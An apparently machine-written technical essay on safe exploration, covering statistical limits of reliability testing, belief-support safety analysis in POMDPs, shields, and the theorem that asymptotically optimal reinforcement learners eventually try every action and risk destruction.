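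Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants have known about this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) start from the same formula and consider a flight-control program that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected time to the first failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy on a test bench and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They conclude that experiments can't establish reliability at this level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

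Such requirements are not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even with one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years. They also treat the safe record in a Bayesian way. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, the probability that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it survives another t hours is

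t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 good hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

An observer who starts with more confidence ends with more, but little of that confidence comes from the test. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, a prior that gives the system even odds of surviving its first million hours adds a million hours to t₀. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the period the system has even odds of surviving rises only from 1,000,000 hours to 1,001,000.

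Engineers have tried to avoid the long test by combining several parts. If three separately written programs vote on every output and fail independently, two will very rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli point out that the independence would itself need testing. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still most likely record no joint failures. In the best-known experiment on the question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would occur if the versions failed independently.

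Much cheaper computing has made long tests easier, at least in simulation. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their argument and noted that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the program that checks the results can be trusted. They also rejected the hard numerical limits that others had read into their work, because what a test can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford.

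A lone agent faces a further problem that doesn't arise on a test bench. If each visit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the agent, an agent that sets out to make three million visits has a 95% chance of dying before it finishes.

### When the trials are not alike

The rule of 3/n assumes that the hazard is the same in every trial. A delayed danger violates this assumption. In the room that locks on the agent's 1,001st step inside, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% for the hazard of the next step after 1,000 safe steps, but the true hazard is 100%.

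If the hazard can depend on the step number, an agent that survives 1,000 steps has made one trial of each step rather than 1,000 trials of one hazard. A single safe trial puts an upper bound of 95% on that step's failure probability, which is almost no information, and the agent has no trials of step 1,001. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if the failure probability changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of the mission, which takes even more testing. For the room, showing that step 1,001 is safe to within one in a million would take three million separate rooms, each run up to that step, which an agent with a single long run can't do.

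Triggers cause the same problem even when the environment does not change over time. Suppose a room locks when the hall light goes out. If the light has never gone out, the record contains no trials of the room under that condition. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of later use, and they warn that software tends to fail on specific, unobvious combinations of events rather than under recognizable stress. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Representative testing is harder with a learning agent because its policy changes, and a million safe steps under last month's policy sample only the places that policy visited.

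We can sometimes reasonably treat different trials as alike. Suppose one builder made all ten doors in the hall, and each is safe with the same unknown probability, instead of being safe or lethal independently of the others. Littlewood and Strigini apply a standard formula to a method of writing software that has succeeded n times out of n. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the success rate, the probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine safe doors, this is 10/11, so the tenth still has a 9% chance of being lethal. Even this estimate depends on the doors being similar enough to share one probability, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

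### Is survival evidence of safety?

An agent that looks back on 100 safe trials might worry that it could not have seen anything else, because a disaster would have killed it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this argument about humanity. People estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions from how often they happened in the past. The paper concludes that such estimates are systematically too low for the worst catastrophes, because nobody can find an event in their own past that would have made their existence impossible.

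Suppose 1,000 agents are in a safe world and 1,000 are in a world where each trial kills with probability 0.01. After 100 trials, all of the first group and about 366 of the second are alive, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.366. Every survivor has the same record of 100 trials without dying, but 73% of the survivors are in the safe world. A surviving agent that began with even odds between the two worlds should therefore assign 73% probability to being in the safe world, just as it would if it had watched the 100 trials from a safe distance.

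The disagreement comes down to one division. For a hazard h, we can write

P(record and survival | h) = P(record | h) × P(survival | record)

Once we know the whole record of past disasters, the chance that anyone survived it no longer depends on h. The last factor is therefore the same for every h, so it cancels when we compare hazards, and the record keeps its ordinary weight. The shadow appears only if we also divide by P(survival | h), which treats survival as known before we consider any evidence. For the 2,000 agents, this division turns 1 and 0.366 into 1 and 1, so the record no longer helps us compare the hazards.

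*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to that step with an example in which nobody's existence is at stake. On an imaginary planet, the sky is more likely to be blue if there have been few catastrophes. People who live under a blue sky have, as a group, seen fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But someone who has the full historical record learns nothing more about the risk from seeing that the sky is blue, and so has no reason to correct their estimate. Crisford argues that survival works the same way. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) accepts that we could not discover a catastrophe in our past that had wiped out all life, but also rejects the claim that this biases our estimates as survivorship bias does.

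The objection seems right for an agent that was there at the first trial. It could have died at any of the 100 trials, so its survival is evidence about the hazard. Survivorship bias does affect an outsider who looks for survivors. If a researcher picks one of the 366 because it is alive and asks for its history, it will report 100 safe trials, as would any agent in the safe world. The researcher learns nothing about the hazard from this without knowing how many agents started.

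## What can an agent do when it knows the dynamics but not its current state?

In the door worlds, the agent didn't know what its actions would do. Suppose instead that it has a complete and correct map of the states, what each action can lead to, and which signals each state can give. It may still not know where on the map it is, like the agent that woke up in one of two identical halls. But before it moves, it can work out whether any policy is certain to keep it out of every trap.

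### Tracking every state the agent could be in

The method uses the *belief support*, the set of states that the trace has not ruled out. At the start, this set contains every possible starting state. After each action a and signal z, the agent replaces its current set B with

B′ = { s′ : some state s in B can lead to s′ under action a, and s′ can produce signal z }

The true state is always in this set, so an agent whose support contains no trap state is not in a trap. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, treat each support as a single state of a new MDP, which the agent can observe fully because it can always compute its own support. We can then find the safe actions by elimination:

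1. List all the supports and discard every one that contains a trap state.
2. For each remaining support and each action, work out the next support for every signal the agent might receive. If any of those supports is on the discard list, delete the action.
3. Discard every support that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The process ends because there are finitely many supports and actions to remove. Every surviving support has at least one action left, and its remaining actions can lead only to surviving supports. An agent that starts in a surviving support and uses only the remaining actions therefore never enters a trap.

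An agent in a discarded support has no such guarantee. Whatever move it makes, some possible signal leads to a support that the procedure discarded earlier, and repeating this step eventually leads to a support that contains a trap state. This gives a sequence of moves and signals that ends in the trap, and its probability is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

This is also why the map depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. Reducing the chance of a slip from one in ten to one in a billion makes the fatal sequence rarer, but its probability stays above zero. Two agents whose beliefs have the same support therefore get the same answer, even if they disagree about which state is likely.

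Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that an agent that only has to avoid bad states doesn't need an exact model of the dynamics. The model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it omits none that do, because extra transitions can only make the agent more cautious. If the agent must also be certain of reaching a goal, the model has to contain exactly the right transitions, because its only route to the goal might otherwise depend on one that never happens.

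### Forward, stay or probe

A robot stands in one of two corridors, A and B, which give the same signal. "Forward" takes it into a safe room from A and over a fatal drop from B. "Stay" changes nothing. "Probe" leaves the robot where it is but shows a green light in A and a red light in B. Elimination gives this result:

| States the robot can't rule out | Forward | Stay | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
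| A and B | deleted | allowed | allowed |
| A only | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| B only | deleted | allowed | allowed |

The robot must probe before it goes forward. If the light is green, its support shrinks to A and it can go on to the room. If the light is red, it knows it is in B and stays there, alive but without the room's reward.

The table would be the same even if the robot started in B only once in a billion runs. An agent that maximized expected reward might skip the probe at those odds, but this procedure does not allow that tradeoff.

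The rule applies even when errors are rare. Suppose the light in B shows green by mistake once in 1,000 probes. Then no number of green lights can rule out B. Ten independent green lights would have a probability of only 10⁻³⁰ in B, yet the support would still contain both corridors and the robot still could not go forward. Like the looks at the lamp, the green lights change the agent's belief without changing its support. The robot can be certain it is in A only if it receives a signal that is impossible in B.

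Now suppose probing in B is fatal. The procedure deletes "probe" for a robot that can't rule out B, which leaves only "stay". The robot is safe, but it will never learn where it is or reach the room. If staying is also fatal because the corridors are about to flood, the support {A, B} has no actions left and the procedure discards it. No policy can then guarantee that the robot survives.

This can happen even when every state has a safe action, so checking each state separately would miss the danger. For example, we could replace "stay" and "probe" with a single action, "back", that is safe in B and fatal in A. A robot that knew its corridor would survive in either one, but a robot that didn't know would have to gamble. It faces the same choice as an agent in Kosoy's pair of MDPs, but it is uncertain about its state rather than the rules.

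Once the procedure has discarded {A, B}, it checks the decisions that lead there. Suppose the robot begins in a lobby with a floor plan on the wall. If it reads the plan first, it will know which corridor it is entering; otherwise it will arrive with the support {A, B} and have no safe way to find out. The next round therefore deletes "enter" for a robot that hasn't read the plan.

### How many supports are there?

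A set of n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, because each state can be in or out of a subset. Ten states give 1,023 possible supports, and 37 give about 137 billion.

Signals reduce the number of possible supports, since a support can contain only states that could have produced the latest signal. The number of supports therefore depends more on how many states produce the same signal than on the total number of states. In one of Junges and colleagues' test problems, an agent crosses a six-by-six grid with fixed traps. It is unsure of its starting position and of how far each move takes it, and it observes only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. This problem has 37 states and about 1.1 billion supports, while the eight-by-eight version has 65 states and about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports. A pursuit problem with 4,232 states has only about 110 million supports, because the agent can receive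 2,202 different signals.

Programs can avoid listing every support. If a policy is certain to be safe when the agent might be in any of ten states, it is also safe when the agent has narrowed them down to four. A program therefore needs to store only the largest safe supports. Junges and colleagues also build up their set from the goal instead of cutting down a larger one. They repeatedly use a solver to find a simple policy that wins from some new support, then add that support to the set. On the eight-by-eight grid, their method took 30 seconds, while a standard model checker working on the full set of supports ran out of memory.

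Building up the set this way may miss some safe supports, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary but never unsafe. Junges and colleagues report that it missed none in their tests, but this evidence is limited because the full calculation finished on only three of the twelve problems.

Another approach, in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025), is to split a large POMDP into smaller ones, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and compute the safe actions in each. Each piece includes the states just across its border, so the calculation also covers moves out of the piece. A model with 60 look-alike states has about 10¹⁸ supports, while four overlapping pieces with 20 states each have about 4 million in total. The method handled environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could. It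 needs a map that divides naturally, and it has to keep track of the agent's possible positions across the borders.

### When do look-alike runs require different decisions?

Control engineers study the same problem in *discrete-event systems*, which are machines whose behavior they describe as a sequence of events, such as "valve opens" or "part arrives". A controller, or *supervisor*, observes some of the events and can block some of them. *On Observability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) gives an exact condition for when the supervisor observes enough to decide which events to block.

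Let K be the set of runs we want to permit, including the beginning of every permitted run. K is *observable* if the following holds for any two runs s and t in K that look the same to the supervisor, and for any event e that could happen next after both:

if s followed by e is in K, then t followed by e is also in K

K is observable if two runs that look alike never require opposite decisions about the next event. The supervisor has to treat such runs alike, as an agent does after the same trace. If K permits an event e after only one of them, the supervisor will either let through a forbidden run or block a permitted one. A supervisor that permits exactly K exists if and only if K is observable and no event that the supervisor can't block leads out of K.

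In the robot example, let K be all the runs that avoid the drop. K contains "start in A, forward" but not "start in B, forward". The two starting positions look the same, so K is not observable. Removing every run in which the robot goes forward without having seen a green light leaves an observable set, which is also the set of runs that elimination allows. K always has a single largest observable subset if the supervisor sees every event it can block, but may not have one otherwise. An agent that knows its own actions meets this requirement.

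In *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, Genc and Lafortune (2009) call a failure *predictable* if an unmistakable warning always comes before it. More precisely, there must be a number n such that every failing run has a point before the failure where all the runs that look the same so far, and have not yet failed, will fail within n more events. If an alarm sounds ten minutes before every boiler explosion and at no other time, the explosions are predictable. They are not predictable if some boilers explode without an alarm, or if the alarm sometimes sounds in boilers that never explode.

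An agent may be able to predict a failure but not avoid it. Suppose a bell rings as soon as the robot steps over the edge in corridor B, a second before it hits the ground. Every fatal run then gives an unmistakable warning, but the robot can't use it. The robot needs the red light, because after seeing it the robot can still stay where it is and live. For the same reason, the red light is not a warning in Genc and Lafortune's sense. Predictability is useful mainly when someone outside the model, such as an operator with an off switch, can still step in after the warning.

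A program can test both conditions in time polynomial in the number of states, because checking either one only requires comparing a few runs at a time. Finding a safe policy takes longer because it requires reasoning about whole sets of states.

### What can a program decide?

Whether an agent can be certain of avoiding traps is *decidable*, meaning that a program, such as elimination, can always answer the question in finite time. The question is still decidable if the agent must also reach a goal with probability 1, but Junges and colleagues describe this version as EXPTIME-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time.

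The problem is hard partly because the agent may need a memory whose size is exponential in the number of states. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, point out that a small memory is often enough in practice. For policies that use only the current signal, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard but suits existing fast solvers.

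Junges and colleagues use a small maze to show what such policies miss. Three corridors look the same halfway down, but the middle one ends at the goal and the outer two end in states that the agent must avoid. An agent halfway down an outer corridor has to go north, cross to the middle one, and then go south past a point that looks the same as where it started, so it must remember that it has crossed.

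Questions about exact probabilities are much harder, such as whether any policy has at least a 99.9% chance of avoiding the trap forever. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no program can answer every question of this kind, even when it is given the complete dynamics, including all the probabilities.

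A program can partly solve this problem by calculating Vₙ, the best chance that any policy has of avoiding the trap for n steps. It can do this for any n because only finitely many deterministic policies differ within n steps, and randomizing among them doesn't improve the best chance. Vₙ never rises as n grows, so if it drops below 99.9% at some n, the answer is no. If the answer is yes, Vₙ never drops below 99.9%, and the program keeps checking larger values of n without ever confirming the answer, just as a finite trace can refute a safety property but never confirm it.

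Certain safety avoids this problem because it depends only on the support of the agent's belief, and there are finitely many supports. Exact probabilities depend on the full belief, and infinitely many beliefs are possible. If we set a deadline, for example by asking whether the agent can have a 99.9% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, the question becomes decidable again, though the calculation may be far too long to carry out.

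### Shields

A *shield* is a filter that removes unsafe actions before a learning agent chooses one. With an accurate map, we can compute the shield in advance by the methods above and let the agent learn by trial and error, using only the actions the shield allows. Even choosing among these at random is safe. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) proves that an agent that does so reaches its target with probability 1 from every support where this is possible, although it may take a very long time.

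Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid problems with hidden information. The table gives the average number of safety violations for one standard learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode:

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
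| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Agents without a shield still made unsafe choices when they received their belief support as an extra input. The support lists the states an agent might be in, but not the states an action might lead to.

In one problem, the agent has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. It can see only a short distance, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one recorded run, the shield blocked the moves south and east because the robot might have been there, and the agent scanned. The scan worked like the probe in the corridor, reducing the set of places where the robot could be. But the shield blocks moves without considering how likely a collision is, and the collisions it prevented in this problem were very unlikely anyway, so it hardly improved the agent's reward.

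The zeros in the table depend on the map. If the map leaves out the drop in corridor B, the shield will let the robot walk over the edge.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) applies the same kind of shield to agents that plan while they act. For large problems, it computes the safe region factor by factor. Like the other shields, this one needs a map in advance.

Some shields learn from catastrophes instead. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes ShieldPPO, which records each combination of state and action that has caused a catastrophe and blocks it from then on. Several agents can share the record, so one car's crash protects the rest of the fleet. The method assumes that something identifies the catastrophic action when it happens, which is a strong assumption because the action that made a crash unavoidable may have come long before it. The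 method also can't prevent the first catastrophe of each kind, so it doesn't protect a lone agent that can't survive one.

### When the cost is performance

A hidden state can increase an agent's loss even when no outcome is fatal. Meng and colleagues built a simulation in which the agent knows the dynamics exactly but sees only an object's position in a plane, not which way it is facing. Two mirror-image orientations produce the same observations and are equally likely, and the agent has to choose between two actions that move the object towards a target. Its loss is the squared distance between the object and the target at the end, so a wrong choice only leaves the object farther from the target.

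The researchers tested 1,536 observation histories with 25 targets each, or 38,400 history-target pairs, and then repeated the test under shifted conditions. The orientation was ambiguous in half of the pairs. In most of these, the same action was best for both orientations, so the ambiguity did not affect the choice of action. The best actions for the two orientations were opposite in 13.5% of all pairs in the original conditions and 15.1% in the shifted ones.

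The unavoidable regret, calculated as for the two identical halls, averaged 0.3319 over all pairs in the original conditions and 0.3977 in the shifted ones. No learning algorithm could reduce these averages, because the calculation already used the true dynamics and the best possible decision for each history. One additional rotation of the object, which corresponds to a survivable probe in the corridor example, removed the regret completely because the two orientations then produced different observations.

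*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that may enter unsafe places but must limit how often it does. The test environment is a seven-by-seven grid. The agent receives one of five signals for the 49 cells: safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal. The signal is random 10% of the time, and the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. It earns a reward at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. Later rewards and costs are discounted, and the expected total cost must not exceed 0.692.

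No policy can guarantee safety here, because a random move can go in any direction and could take the agent into an unsafe cell before it reaches the goal. The signals are also random, so no signal ever rules out a cell. The elimination procedure would discard the starting support and give the agent no guidance, but with a limit on expected cost the agent can still tell better policies from worse ones.

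The researchers varied how many past steps the agent could remember. The results are averages over the policies that the algorithm produced in 10,000 rounds of training:

| Past steps remembered | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

Memory improved both reward and safety, but the agent exceeded its cost limit in every case. A planner that knew the dynamics and used the complete trace earned a reward of about 3.426 with a cost of 0.684, just within the limit. When the whole grid was visible, the best policy earned 4.162 at the same limit. Even with good planning, then, hiding the state reduced the reward by about 18%.

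The guarantees in this work are also much weaker than a shield's. They cover the average over all the policies tried in training, so an individual policy may be far worse. They assume that old information loses its value at a steady rate as new signals arrive, which is false in the two identical halls. If the agent saw a red or a blue corridor on its way in and then stays where it is, nothing it sees later replaces that memory. An agent that remembers only its last four steps will have forgotten the colour, its only evidence of which door is lethal, by the fifth.

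## What happens to a learner that must eventually find the best policy?

An agent with a correct model of its environment can work out which actions are safe before taking them. An agent without one has to learn it by acting. Much of reinforcement learning theory consists of proofs that such a learner approaches the best possible policy, and nearly all of these proofs assume that there are no traps. If we drop that assumption but still require the learner to eventually find the best policy in every possible environment, the requirement pushes the learner into danger.

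### How standard theory assumes the trap away

The most common assumption is that the environment is ergodic in the loose sense, which specialists call *communicating*. Osband and Van Roy (2016) explain in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* that, without resets, an algorithm can guarantee that its regret per step goes to zero only if the environment is connected in this or a similar way.

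Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how well connected an environment is by its *diameter*, D. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second fastest on average. D is the longest of these average times. For an environment with S states and A actions, they give an algorithm whose total regret after T steps is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

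D × S × √(AT)

The diameter D appears in the regret bound because a bad experiment can take the learner to a poor region, from which it may need about D steps to return. Suppose the door of the lethal room opens from the inside with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent then needs 10 steps on average to get out, so D is 10 and the agent loses 5 units of reward each time it enters by mistake. If the probability is 0.001, D is 1,000 and the agent loses 500. The number of steps needed to bring regret per step below a given level grows with the square of D, so the agent needs about 10,000 times as many steps in the second case. If the door never opens from the inside, D is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

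No algorithm can avoid this dependence. Auer and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, some environment with diameter D causes regret of at least a constant times √(DSAT). When D reaches T/(SA), that expression equals T, so the regret is linear in T. A finite diameter therefore helps only if the run is much longer than the diameter, since a robot that runs for one year cannot escape a pit that takes ten years to climb out of.

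Recent work still relies on similar conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes a communicating environment so that the agent can carry out diagnostic tasks from any starting point. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a weaker condition, under which the agent can get from any state to those that the best policy keeps visiting. That condition also excludes traps.

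An infinite diameter doesn't always mean danger, because it also arises when a model includes states that the agent can never enter. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a simulated taxi. Its states are all the combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, and 100 of the 500 can't occur from any permitted start. The algorithm of Auer and colleagues is *optimistic*, which means that it follows the best policy for the most rewarding environment that still fits its data. In the taxi problem, it kept trying to reach the impossible states in case they were valuable, and its regret grew linearly. (In the hall, an optimistic agent opens the door at once.)

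Fruit and colleagues' own algorithm, TUCRL, stops treating an unseen state as a possible result of an action once it has tried the action more than √(t/SA) times by step t. If S × A is 100, the threshold is 100 tries after a million steps and 1,000 after 100 million. Because the threshold rises, the algorithm occasionally tries the action again. Its regret bound uses only the diameter of the part of the environment that the agent can move around in, so unreachable states don't worsen the bound.

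The paper's abstract presents TUCRL as working in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. TUCRL handles states the agent can't reach, but its proof assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The proof therefore doesn't cover the lethal door world, where the agent can enter the room but can't come back.

*Resets* are a second way around the problem. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, divide the run into episodes of a known length τ and prove a bound on expected regret of τ × S × √(AT), again ignoring constants and logarithms. This has the same form as the earlier bound, with τ in place of D. A mistake can reduce reward only until the episode ends. This approach implicitly assumes that someone outside the agent can repair any damage. The guarantees in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior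 Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are sharper, but they too apply to episodes of fixed length.

A third approach compares the learner with the best policy from the learner's current state. Auer and colleagues mention earlier work by Strehl and Littman that makes this comparison along the learner's own path. Suppose an agent opens the lethal door at step 1 of 100. Opening it is worth 0.5 per step less than staying, so the shortfall at that step is 0.5. At each of the other 99 steps, the agent does as well as any policy could from inside the room, so its shortfall is 0. The average shortfall over the run is only 0.005, even though the agent has earned nothing.

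### Asymptotic optimality

This third approach leads to the weakest of the standard goals. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is by then. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version. Both are based on the gap between the best policy's discounted value and the agent's own, given the trace so far. Value is scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5.

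- An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, this gap goes to zero in every environment of the class.
- It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero in every environment of the class.

For example, suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million steps it has made only 20 bad pulls, so the average gap approaches zero. But the gap at each bad pull never shrinks, so the agent satisfies the weak condition in this environment and fails the strong one.

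Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can satisfy the strong version. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) say that this result applies only to agents that never randomize. Cohen and colleagues cite a later agent, Inq, that does randomize and satisfies the strong version under ordinary discounting.

Cohen and colleagues consider all *computable* environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate to any accuracy. These include environments that change over time and ones with traps. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker goal than low regret from the first step, because an agent in a trap can still achieve it. They show that even this goal is enough to destroy an agent.

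### The theorem

The theorem assumes *No Heaven*, meaning that in the true environment no sequence of actions has a value that approaches the maximum of 1. Rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often. For example, the reward can alternate between 1 and 0, which keeps the value near 0.5. But the assumption fails if the agent can obtain longer and longer unbroken runs of 1, because its value then approaches 1. The safe door world also violates the assumption, because the room gives a reward of 1 forever, but lowering that reward to 0.9 would satisfy it. The theorem needs this assumption because an agent already certain of the maximum has nothing to gain from trying anything else.

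The theorem also needs a definition of what remains possible for the agent. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if four things exist:

1. a recognizable situation that keeps recurring forever,
2. a computable policy to follow from that situation,
3. a fixed number of steps, k, for which to follow it,
4. a fixed probability ε above zero, such that following the policy for k steps from that situation always causes the event with probability greater than ε.

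Suppose a robot passes the edge of a cliff every day, and turning left and driving three steps always gives it more than a 1% chance of falling. Then the fall is accessible infinitely often. An event has *become inaccessible* if there is no combination of a plan, a number of steps and a fixed probability ε > 0 for which the plan infinitely often has more than an ε chance of causing the event within that many steps. The event may still be possible. For example, if the chance of falling halves each time the robot passes, it never reaches zero, but it eventually drops below any fixed ε.

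Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true environment satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result covers only opportunities that recur in at least a fixed fraction of all steps. A cliff the robot passes every tenth step would count, but one it passes only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would not.

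The event in the theorem can be anything, including something good. The paper's title comes from applying it to the event "the agent gets destroyed". The argument is designed not to depend on how destruction is defined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

### Why the agent must try everything

An example from Fruit and colleagues shows why a learner can't give up on an option. An agent can earn 0.5 per step, or it can take an action that earns nothing but has an unknown probability ε of moving it to a state where it can earn 1 per step. If ε is 0, the good state is unreachable and every attempt is wasted, but no number of failures proves that ε is 0. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find the good state reasonably fast for every positive ε and also keep its regret growing only logarithmically when ε is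 0.

Cohen and colleagues' "Try Everything" lemma extends this idea to all computable environments. Suppose there is a lever in the hall. The agent has pulled it three times, has earned nothing on those steps, and otherwise earns 0.5 per step. The proof shows that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can't stop there:

1. Assume that the agent never pulls the lever again, although it could do so at any time.
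2. Define a mimicking environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the fourth pull and then pays 1 at every step forever.
3. The fourth pull never comes, so every trace has the same probability in both environments, as with the lethal copy.
4. The agent's value is therefore about 0.5 in the copy too. The best policy there is to pull the lever, which has a value of 1, so the gap is about 0.5 at every step.
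5. The copy is computable, because a program only has to run the true environment and count pulls. It therefore belongs to the class, and since the gap in it never closes, the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. This contradicts the starting assumption.

The fourth pull will probably give no reward either, but there is another copy of the environment in which the fifth pull does. The agent therefore has to pull the lever infinitely often.

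The same holds for longer routines, such as one that starts at the lever and lasts five steps. By the argument above, the agent takes the first step infinitely often. Each time, taking the second step would complete the first two, and some copy gives the maximum reward forever if the agent completes them once more. The agent therefore can't decline the second step forever either, and repeating the argument extends this to all five steps. The lemma covers every computable deterministic policy, every recognizable situation that keeps recurring, and every finite number of steps.

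For each copy in which the fourth pull leads to heaven, there is another in which it kills the agent, and the trace supports both equally. Asymptotic optimality still favors pulling. An agent that refuses to pull falls short of the best policy forever in the first copy, while one that pulls in the second falls short only at that moment, because no policy could do better once the agent is destroyed.

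The last step from trying everything to destruction is simple. If each try destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, whatever happened before, its chance of surviving N tries that don't overlap is at most

(1 − ε)ᴺ

If ε is 1%, fewer than 0.7% of agents survive 500 tries, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.0066. If ε is one in a million, survival falls to the same level after about five million tries. The lemma guarantees infinitely many tries, so the chance of surviving them all is zero in both cases.

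This argument works only if the danger stays above a fixed level. A learner could face some danger at every step and still have a good chance of surviving forever, provided that it explored less and less dangerously. For example, if the risks at successive steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it survives forever with probability 1/2. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent can't reduce its risk this way, because it has to repeat the same 1% risk forever. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) also writes survival as a product of the chances of surviving each step. It concludes that agents without resets inevitably end up in an irreversible state if they can't completely avoid the hazard, which is too strong because the risk can shrink quickly enough for an agent to survive.

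### How much does the theorem prove?

The theorem is about agents that must succeed in *every* computable environment. If the agent may rule out some environments in advance, the proof can fail, because the copy with the hidden reward may be one of those ruled out. For example, an agent that knows the lever does the same thing on every pull can stop testing it once it has learned what the lever does.

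The theorem also gives no timescale for when an actual agent will come to harm. Tries made "infinitely often" could come at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each ten times later than the last. On that schedule, an agent would make only 12 tries in a trillion steps and, at 1% risk per try, would still have about an 89% chance of being intact.

Simulations give some evidence that such a learner can fall into a trap quickly. Cohen and colleagues tested three agents on a ten-by-ten grid, where each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents were Inq; BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold; and one using Thompson sampling, which picks a possible environment at random and acts as if it were the real one. All three explored until they fell into traps. The grid had far more traps than most real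 settings, so these runs don't show how long an agent would last elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues also state that these three agents try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

The alternative to destruction is also less grim than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible, but they note that a chess program that can't destroy itself is not incapacitated in any ordinary sense. For a person or an autopilot, they argue, losing every means of self-destruction would mean losing a huge amount of ability, since even a pen can be dangerous.

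That is reasonable for an agent that has to lose its abilities to become safe. But the second outcome also covers an agent whose surroundings are harmless. In the safe door world, no trap was ever accessible, so the theorem holds there without the agent losing anything. If engineers put up a barrier that a robot can't get past, falling off the cliff becomes inaccessible even though the robot's motors still work perfectly. A fence the robot could take down would not be enough, because an agent that tries everything would also try that.

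### Objections from readers

One of the paper's authors posted it on the forum LessWrong under the title *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, with the advice "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." The post recommends leaving exploration to a trusted person or system, and the paper develops this approach with an agent called Mentee.

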